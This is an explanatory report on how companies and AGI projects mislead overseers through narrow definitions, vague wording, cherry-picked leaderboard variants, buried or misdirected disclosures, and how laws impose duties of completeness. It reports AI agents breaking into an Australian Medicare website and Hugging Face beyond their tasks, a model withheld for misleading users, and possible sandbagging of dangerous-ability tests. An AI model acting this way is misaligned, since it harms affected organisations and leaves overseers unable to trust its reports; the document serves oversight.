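James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf, opening it and reading it. Heilman (2014), on a personal website, argued that Clapper was probably relying on the Defense Department regulation that defined the term. A special definition can be legitimate, because lawyers need precise terms and staff need to know when privacy rules begin to apply. The department changed its definition in 2016, so that collection now happens "upon receipt", according to its fact sheet (Department of Defense, 2016).

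AI projects could define many words this way. "Deployed" might mean sold to customers, which would leave out a model that thousands of employees use every day. "Incident" might mean an event that harmed someone outside the company.

### Vague statements about training data

A vague statement can mislead as effectively as a private definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their models' training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 of these summaries and graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

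Readers learn almost nothing from some of the wording. Microsoft's summary describes a step that the company "may use" to filter out illegal content, which is true whether or not it used the step. Anthropic's gives a date up to which it collected "some data", but not when it collected the rest. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions. Developers are asked in the official template to list the websites that their own software copied, but AIAL found no developer that did.

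Broad categories have a similar effect. Google published one document for a whole family of models, although AIAL says their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which often showed important differences. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna, so the duty to publish depends on what counts as a separate model.

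AIAL calls its analysis preliminary, and the grades reflect its own reading of the law. Vague wording may also come from cautious lawyers rather than an intention to mislead. Whatever the motive, an overseer can ask whether a vague sentence would still be true if the company had done the opposite. If it would, the overseer should ask the company to state what it did with one named model.

### Choosing one model variant out of many

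A precise score can also mislead if the reader does not know how many other scores there were. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

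*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

Every score is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. A company that publishes its highest score is likely to pick one that was lucky as well as good. The expected value of the best of N scores is higher than that of any one score, E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k], provided there are at least two scores and they vary.

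To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the uncertainty ranges for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. It argued that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The paper gives this criticism some support, since it puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise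 a model's chance of winning from 50% to under 52%. It added that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive.

Both sides have an interest in the result. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, which Arena runs. Nobody outside saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so the real gain is unknown.

New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the company tested a different model from the one it released. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

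The site has since tightened its rules. In a September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) openly allowed companies to test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. It marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the public version had enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena (2026) also required written confirmation that the tested model was identical to the one the company intended to release. For models that are already public, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that testing can't stop once it has started and that the score will appear. The paper had asked for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants, which the 2025 policy did not require.

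An AGI project reporting to a partner state might want a low score on tests for dangerous abilities. It could test ten variants and report only the weakest, and no later votes would correct the result. If the project registered each test in advance, as drug companies do with trials, the partner state would know how many results to expect.

### A procedure for reading a reassuring claim

An overseer can check a claim for framing in four steps:

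1. **Restate the claim in the overseer's own definitions.** Replace words such as "deployed" or "autonomous" with a full description, then ask the project to confirm the new sentence in writing.
2. **Ask for the denominator.** Find out how many models, attempts and tasks the figure comes from, and how many the project left out. OpenAI's statements about the scale of its agents' activity need the same question.
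3. **Ask for the next reporting date, and for the figure on the day before it.** A large change between the two days needs an explanation. Lehman built up its position over about a week, so one day may not be enough. The overseer should also ask for the figure on a date that the project could not have predicted.
4. **Recompute the headline under the least favourable reasonable category.** A category is reasonable if an independent expert could defend it. For Lehman, this meant counting Repo 105 as borrowing.

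Suppose a project tells a partner state, "On 30 June, our most capable model in use completed 18% of AI research tasks autonomously." The project's safety policy requires stricter controls at 25%.

The partner state first asks what "autonomously" means. The project replies that it counted only tasks with no human input. In another 34 tasks, the only input was an employee clicking to approve the next step, which the partner state would count as autonomous. The denominator is 200 tasks. The model completed 36 of them, but the project says that faults in the test software cut off 60 of the 200.

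The figure for 29 June is the same as for 30 June. The partner state then picks 20 June at random and learns that staff were using a newer model on that date. The project took that model offline for maintenance on 27 June and restored it on 3 July. The newer model had taken the same test.

| How the partner state counts | Tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the project reported it | 36 of 200 | 18% |
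| Without the 60 faulty tasks | 36 of 140 | 26% |
| Also counting tasks where staff only clicked to approve | 70 of 140 | 50% |
| The same count for the newer model | 84 of 140 | 60% |

The least favourable reasonable figure is therefore 60%. It would be unreasonable to add tasks in which an employee had told the model how to solve the problem.

The project could fairly object that it set its 25% limit for work with no human input, so 60% is the wrong figure to compare with that limit. Without human input, the newer model completed 45 tasks, which is 32% of the 140 tasks without faults but 22.5% of all 200. Whether the project has crossed its limit therefore depends on the 60 faulty tasks. The partner state should ask for the logs of those tasks and have the project fix and rerun them.

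## Spotting burial: volume, scattering and the wrong addressee

A project can bury a fact in a huge file, scatter it across many documents and offices, or send it to someone who can't act on it. Any of these can also happen by accident. Investigators found both scattered information and deliberate deception in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

### Boeing and the office that set pilot training

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The planes had new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer counteract the software. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, according to a fact sheet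 from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly. During development, it extended the software to low speeds, including just after take-off. It also raised the most MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Anyone who knew only the original design would have thought MCAS was much less dangerous than it had become.

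The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review how it had approved the software. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", as Shepardson and Freed reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). Boeing's technical description did not fully explain when MCAS activated or how strongly it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification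 Report* (2019).

These findings describe scattered and incomplete information, which can happen without any intent to deceive. Boeing admitted to a narrower, deliberate concealment in a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The group, which decides what training pilots need for a new model, then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the manuals for American airlines left it out too.

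Meanwhile, other Boeing employees told the FAA staff responsible for deciding whether the plane was airworthy that MCAS would be used more widely, according to a summary of the agreement on the legal commentary site JD Supra. The FAA staff who set the training did not know about the change.

The Justice Department counted the disclosure to the other office in Boeing's favour and agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, at the low end of the range in its guidelines. Giving that credit is reasonable when deciding how far the guilt extended inside the company. But for an overseer, a company telling the wrong office can be worse than it telling nobody, because the company can later state truthfully that it told the FAA.

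The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accused Boeing of much wider concealment, saying it had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots in several critical instances. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The deception of the training office is the best-established part of the case because Boeing admitted it.

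A partner state has the same weakness if several of its ministries deal with an AGI project. Suppose the project's AI agents can now work unsupervised for a week. The project tells the science ministry, but the defence ministry still relies on a briefing that gave a limit of one hour. The project has informed the partner state, but the officials who plan its defences don't know.

The state can look for scattered disclosures by asking each ministry to write down what the system can do and under what conditions, then comparing the answers. It should also keep one list of who received each document. If the project claims it "informed the government", officials can then look up which office it informed and what it told that office.

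### Why complex reports mislead readers

The MAX case involved thousands of documents and years of work, so it is hard to tell how much complexity itself contributed. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the effect of complexity in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a laboratory experiment with pairs of players. The sender knew a secret number and had to report it truthfully, and the receiver guessed the number from the report. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

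The sender could choose how complex to make the report. To report a 3, the sender could show "3" or a string of numbers such as 7, −4, 9, −8 and −1, which the receiver had to add up within a time limit. Both reports are true and contain everything the receiver needs.

In theory, complexity should not help the sender. Suppose the secret number is between 1 and 10. A sender with a 10 has nothing to hide and reports it plainly. A receiver who doesn't do the sum can then assume that a complex report hides a 9 or lower, and would guess about 5. A sender with a 9 is therefore better off reporting it plainly too. The same reasoning then applies to an 8, and so on down to the lowest numbers. Economists call this unravelling.

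In the experiment, senders chose complex reports more than half the time and hid low numbers by doing so. Senders benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing the complex reports.

What an overseer should do depends on why receivers made these mistakes. In their 2018 first draft, Jin and colleagues concluded that receivers understood why senders used complexity but overestimated their own ability to work out the answer. In the published version, they also considered that some receivers might be naive about the senders' motives. A warning would help naive inspectors, but overconfident ones already suspect the project and still think they can cope with its file, so the overseer has to make the file easier to read.

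Complexity also isn't proof that a project is hiding something. Aghamolla and Smith (2023), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that company managers sometimes use complex reports to obscure information and sometimes to provide it. They found that complexity does not simply rise as a company's performance gets worse. A long report on a dangerous model may just be thorough.

### The odds of finding five pages in 12,000

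Suppose a project hands over 12,000 pages, about the length of Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration, and only five of them matter. An inspector has time to read 600 pages, or 5% of the file, and picks them at random. Each important page has a 95% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.95⁵, or 77%. The inspector has only about a 23% chance of seeing even one.

The inspector would have to read about 1,550 pages for an even chance of seeing at least one of the five pages, and about 4,400 for a 90% chance. If the fact is scattered, so that a reader needs all five pages to understand it, the inspector would have to read about 10,450 pages for an even chance of seeing them all.

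Sampling works much better for common problems. If 50 pages mattered instead of five, the same 600 pages would give a 92% chance of finding at least one. An inspector can therefore use a random sample to judge whether a project's test records are generally sloppy, but not to rule out a single bad result.

Most readers start with the summary and turn to the sections that look important. This is quicker than sampling pages at random if the project has labelled its sections honestly. If it hasn't, the labels lead readers away from the important pages, and a random sample would work better.

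### How OpenAI told Australia about a break-in

A short message can also fail to reach anyone who understands its importance. In June 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI asked it to find how much the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the model couldn't find the figure, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

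OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the later events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
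| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the website has a security flaw |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the break-in public |

OpenAI sent the email to an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, said the inbox receives a lot of spam, according to Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026). OpenAI sent the email at least 29 days after it recorded the break-in. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

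The wording also made the incident look smaller. The email began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. A vulnerability is a flaw in the agency's website, and researchers often report such flaws. The next sentences explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files and write one to the server. But when the agency's head of cybersecurity first alerted other executives, he told them about "a potential vulnerability".

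OpenAI also said in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. By 28 September, when OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was saying that the model had retrieved credentials, as IT-Online reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, but Australian officials still had a reassuring statement about credentials for 18 days before OpenAI published the correction.

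OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September but didn't mention the break-in, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relayed reporting by The Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about it, but OpenAI's security team had known for at least 20 days by then.

On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said they had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The second explanation is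 plausible, since security researchers normally report flaws to technical staff. The email also offered a briefing and evidence, which a company trying to hide the break-in would be unlikely to offer. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. The case looks more like poor judgement than deliberate burial, but the effect on the government was much the same.

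Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company had already changed its practice and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had also asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

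Under Lehane's promise, the duty to notify begins when OpenAI is confident, and OpenAI decides when that is. He gave a fair reason for leaving the deadline to governments. Some want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A government can have both by requiring a short first notice within a fixed number of hours after any employee records a suspected incident, and a full report later. It should also give the company an address that government staff monitor day and night.

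### Five remedies, and how a project could get around them

An overseer can require a **ranked summary**, which lists the ten facts most likely to change its decisions, in order of importance, with a page reference for each. Because the project does the ranking, it could list ten harmless facts, or put the worrying one ninth under a dull heading. The overseer can make this harder by setting the order itself, for example by requiring the summary to start with the highest score on each dangerous ability under any test conditions. In the invented report on computer intrusion, the 78 solved tasks would then come first instead of on page 612.

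An **index** brings scattered facts together by listing every page that mentions a given system. An entry for MCAS would have let an FAA engineer find each description of the software and check whether they agreed. But an index is useful only if readers know what to look up. Someone concerned about hacking wouldn't know to look up "configuration C", the label the invented project gave its worrying test. The overseer should supply the headings itself and insist on a searchable file, so that its staff don't depend on the index alone.

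Unlike either of these, a **log of changes since the last report** shows the overseer what is new. It lists the old value, the new value, the date of each change and who was notified. If every FAA office had received such a log, the training office would have learned that MCAS now worked at low speeds.

The log has the weakness that Kwon and Casper found in disclosure rules, because the project can class each small change as immaterial. Ten successive improvements of 4% each compound to 48%. The overseer should therefore also ask the project to compare the current system with the last version the overseer approved. This comparison works even if the project rewrites its tests between reports, as long as it has to rerun the old tests on the new system.

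A **named recipient** would have helped most in Australia. The project sends every report to a particular official, who must acknowledge it within a day; otherwise the project must telephone a deputy. But one person can be ill, overworked or too friendly with the project, or may not understand a technical message. The report can also go to the wrong person. In Boeing's case, the FAA staff who heard about the change to MCAS were not the ones who set pilot training. The overseer should name at least two recipients, one who understands the technology and one who makes decisions, and require the project to send both the same text.

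Finally, the overseer can set a **page limit with annexes**, allowing perhaps 20 pages for the main report and any amount of supporting material. A limit alone gives the project an excuse to omit facts or move them to an annex, so the overseer can add a rule that any fact belonging in the main report counts as undisclosed if it appears only in an annex. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 has a similar aim, since it requires businesses buying insurance to disclose their risks in a reasonably clear and accessible way. A project might respond by cramming the main report with abbreviated text, so the overseer also needs the right to send back a report that its staff can't follow.

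### Using AI to read the file

An AI model can read all 12,000 pages, which removes the need to sample, but it will still make mistakes. Suppose it has a 90% chance of flagging each important page and a 2% chance of flagging each of the others. Staff then have about 245 pages to read. If the model's mistakes are independent, it is almost certain to flag at least one of the five important pages, but it has only a 59% chance of flagging all five.

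But the mistakes may not be independent. If the project uses the same bland label on all five pages, a model that misses one will probably miss the rest.

OpenAI used AI to search about 50 petabytes of data in a review of its own records and flag material for people to examine. The review found the Australian break-in, which the government's own systems had missed, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. According to Information Age, the review was costing more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 specialised chips.

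Few overseers have the resources for a search like this, and because OpenAI was searching its own records with its own models, an outsider has to trust the results. An overseer can test such a review by having someone plant records of staged incidents in the data and counting how many the reviewers find. It can test its own reading tool in the same way, by adding a few made-up but alarming pages to a copy of the file.

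The overseer also has to keep the file confidential. In 2023, people reviewing grant applications for the Australian government reportedly put applicants' work into tools such as ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. An overseer can avoid sending the file to an outside company by running the model on its own computers, although that may mean using a weaker model than the project has.

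AI review is harder to rely on when the project's own AI writes the file. This is already happening on a small scale. The Guardian Australia found that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email to Services Australia, although people checked the final version and sent it. When a member of parliament asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to draft it, he said he didn't think so but would check. A senior executive may therefore not know which parts of a notice an AI wrote.

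Writing used to take staff time, which put some limit on how much a project could send. An AI can produce thousands of extra pages at almost no cost, and each page can be accurate and relevant. The project could also run its draft through publicly available AI models and reword the passages they flag until they stop flagging them. The overseer's model may be one of these, or similar enough to make the same mistakes.

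The AI might even mislead both the project and its overseers. According to Qubit, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it was more likely to mislead users and to go beyond its assigned task. If a project used such a model to write a report on the project, the staff who signed the report might not notice what the model had played down. Ordinary errors are a risk too. The consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that it had prepared partly with generative AI and that allegedly cited nonexistent works.

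An overseer can reduce these risks by asking for original records, such as test logs and tables of results, along with any text that an AI wrote about them. It can then have models from at least two other developers summarize the records without seeing the project's version. Staff should start with the passages where the summaries disagree, and ask a named employee of the project to explain each difference.

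## Writing a duty of completeness

A project can mislead its overseer through omission, framing or burial without making a false statement, so a rule that only forbids false statements still allows all three. An overseer that wants a complete account has to write that requirement into the law or agreement, because courts may refuse to infer it. The US Supreme Court unanimously refused to do so in 2024 and again in 2025.

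### Why a ban on false statements is not enough

Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, took over collecting its loans. In 2018 Thompson received an invoice for $269,120.58, which covered the $219,000 he had borrowed plus interest. He phoned the company handling the loans, told the agent he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from", and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that amount in 2011, but the two later loans added $109,000.

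A jury convicted Thompson under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC. The lower courts upheld the conviction because his words were at least misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, holding that a misleading statement can be true and that a true statement is not false. An example from the oral argument was a surgeon who truthfully says he has performed an operation a hundred times but doesn't mention that only one patient survived. Congress had written "false or misleading" into many other laws but left "misleading" out of this one.

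The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Thompson's words were false in context. Justice Jackson thought the jury had already settled that question, as The Hill reported in *Supreme Court sides with ex-Chicago alderperson in corruption conviction appeal*. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false as an answer to "did you borrow $269,000?" The Court had also read the perjury statute strictly in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

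Adding the word "misleading" to a rule would cover a phone call like Thompson's, but not complete silence. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

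Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income. Moab brought its claim under Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule that covers omissions that make the "statements made" misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. The Court also rejected Moab's argument that investors, knowing that companies must disclose such trends, take silence to mean there are none.

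The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules after the decision, and a different provision lets investors sue over a registration statement that leaves out a fact "required to be stated therein". But Moab could not use the anti-fraud rule to enforce a duty that Macquarie owed under another rule. A partner state could be in the same position if the project owes its reports to the host country's regulator and the regulator chooses not to act. The agreement should therefore say that the project owes the duty directly to each overseer that relies on it.

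### The fault under North Anna

American nuclear law has gone much further than the rules in either case. Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied for licences to build four reactors at North Anna, Virginia. It did not tell the regulator that the site had a geological fault. In 1975 a licensing board found 12 material false statements and fined the company $60,000, the most severe penalty in the board's 13-year history (*VEPCO at Fault*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Appeals within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduced this to seven statements and a fine of $32,500.

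VEPCO went to court to argue that the NRC had misread the law. A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, went to court to argue that the fine was too small. The Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) rejected both arguments and accepted three rulings by the NRC:

- A company can make a "material false statement" without knowing that it is false. Everyone in the case agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements.
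- Information is material if a reasonable member of the regulator's staff "should consider the information in question in doing his job".
- Silence about an issue of major importance to a licensing decision can count as a material false statement.

In *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding that the fault was inactive and that the plant needed no changes. VEPCO still broke the law by not mentioning the fault, because the regulator was entitled to know about it and reach its own conclusion. DuPont had made that kind of judgment itself when it decided that its data on pregnant workers was not worth reporting.

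The NRC was more lenient about opinions. It cleared VEPCO on 12 other charges. Two of these concerned a consultant's opinion, and the NRC cleared the company on them because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had investigated properly. An AGI project should have the same protection for its honest forecasts, which will often be wrong.

Even this strict rule depended on someone discovering the omission. The North Anna Environmental Coalition claimed in a 1978 letter that only its efforts had made the fault public. The coalition had reason to emphasise its role, but what it describes resembles the DuPont case, in which the EPA learned about the missing findings from a lawyer.

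A court that applied the reasoning in *Thompson* might not agree today that silence is a "false statement", but the NRC no longer has to rely on that reading. Its rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), 10 CFR 50.9, requires that whatever a licence holder gives the regulator "shall be complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule was in force when the operator of Davis-Besse sent its letters about the reactor head.

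The second half of the rule is weaker. A licence holder must report information with significant implications for safety within two working days, even if nobody has asked for it. But it breaks this part only if it fails to report information that it "has identified" as significant. If staff never classify a finding that way, the company doesn't have to report it. This protects honest companies from punishment for missing something, but it also rewards a company for not reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Under this wording, it would be lawful for staff in the invented project to discuss the 78 solved hacking tasks and write nothing down.

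### Fair presentation in insurance law

A business buying insurance knows much more about its risks than the insurer does, just as an AGI project knows more than its overseers. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 deals with this through a duty of "fair presentation", which has applied to business insurance since August 2016.

Before the contract begins, the business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement on whether to accept the risk and on what terms, so the test depends on the reader, as it did at North Anna. What the business ought to know includes anything that a reasonable search would have revealed, and a person who suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. A business therefore can't avoid the duty by not searching its own files, although the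 Act does not require it to run new tests.

The business must also present the information in a way that would be "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". Parliament aimed this at data dumping, in which a client sends a huge, undigested file and leaves the insurer to find the problem. A very short or cryptic presentation can also fail the test. Under this rule, a result on page 612 labelled "configuration C" would probably not count as disclosed.

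Under the Act, the business need not repeat what the insurer already knows, but the insurer "knows" something only if the people deciding on the policy know it. The insurer is also responsible for facts that other staff should have passed on, or that its decision-makers could easily have looked up. This divides responsibility fairly in a case like Boeing's, where the news reached the wrong FAA office.

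If the business deliberately or recklessly concealed a fact, the insurer can cancel the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the omission was innocent or careless, the insurer can only put itself in the position it would have been in had it known the fact. For example, if it charged £10,000 but would have charged £40,000, it pays a quarter of each claim.

Two features of the Act would work badly for an AGI project. The duty mostly ends when the contract begins, but a project's models change every month. A business can also satisfy the duty without disclosing a circumstance, if it gives enough information to alert a prudent insurer to ask more questions. A project could use this rule to defend a vague hint as full disclosure.

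The UK may soon have a broader duty for public bodies. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and would make serious failures a crime. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster and the police's false accounts of it. In January 2026 the government postponed a House of Commons vote on the bill after bereaved families and members of parliament objected to how the duty would apply to intelligence officers. Because the duty would apply mainly during inquiries, it would come too late to warn an overseer.

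### What AI laws require

Current AI laws all forbid some kinds of misleading information, but they cover different documents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the amended New York law. The federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Obernolte dated 22 July.

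| Law | Wording on misleading or incomplete information | Deadlines | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Bans "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answers to the European Commission | The Commission sets one in each request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | 15 days for critical safety incidents; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
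| New York, RAISE Act | Bans materially false or misleading reports to the regulator | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Bans knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying "a false impression" in a public report on a model | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1m per violation for each day it continues | Not law |

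Only the European rule includes the word "incomplete", and it covers only answers to a request. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, mention the possible fines and specify what information it requires, so it has to know what to ask for. It can then fine a company for a partial answer like the one DuPont gave the EPA in 1997, even if the company was only negligent.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on conveying a false impression is the broadest of the American provisions, because it would cover misleading framing as well as false statements. But it would apply only to the public report that a developer issues when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no such report. Developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.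 The ban would not cover those summaries, but general criminal law on deceiving federal agencies would still apply to them.

The bill is stricter about outside assessors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor's lead partner would have to sign a statement that each report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". The developer would have to reply to each assessment, and a material omission from that reply could cost it $1 million a day.

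Connecticut's new law, SB 5, requires large developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues. A chief executive who wanted to keep one of these reports from the board would have to leave it out of a summary that must by law cover them all.

Overseers should define the terms that projects use, so that they can test what projects say. In a lawsuit over Cruise, a self-driving car company, a court allowed claims about the phrase "Level 4 autonomy" to proceed because an industry standard defines it. The court dismissed claims about "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver. Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, conclude that companies are safer using plain, non-technical language in public. That advice makes sense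 for a company that fears lawsuits, but it would leave overseers with statements that are harder to test.

### How a narrow definition makes silence lawful

A project has to report an incident only if the event meets the legal definition of one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They concluded that the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

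The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the losses were far smaller. This leaves the category for models that deceive their own developer, in which every one of these conditions must hold:

1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
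2. This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to make them attack a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
3. The behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because almost any gain in capability increases the risk a little, and this incident was a long way from mass injury.

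A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise a company to stay silent about the most serious AI security incident known at the time. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. The same reading would probably have excused silence about the break-in at the Australian Medicare website.

Under the definition, a company doesn't have to tell anyone that something needs investigating until it knows what the investigation would find. Arnold and Llerena note that even when the law requires a report, the company has to give little more than the date and a brief summary.

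The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement of harm for two kinds of incident, unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model. But it does not define loss of control, so a developer that shut its agents down after two days could claim it never lost control of them. The bill's rule on timing is better. The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whereas OpenAI's promise to Singapore takes effect once the company is confident.

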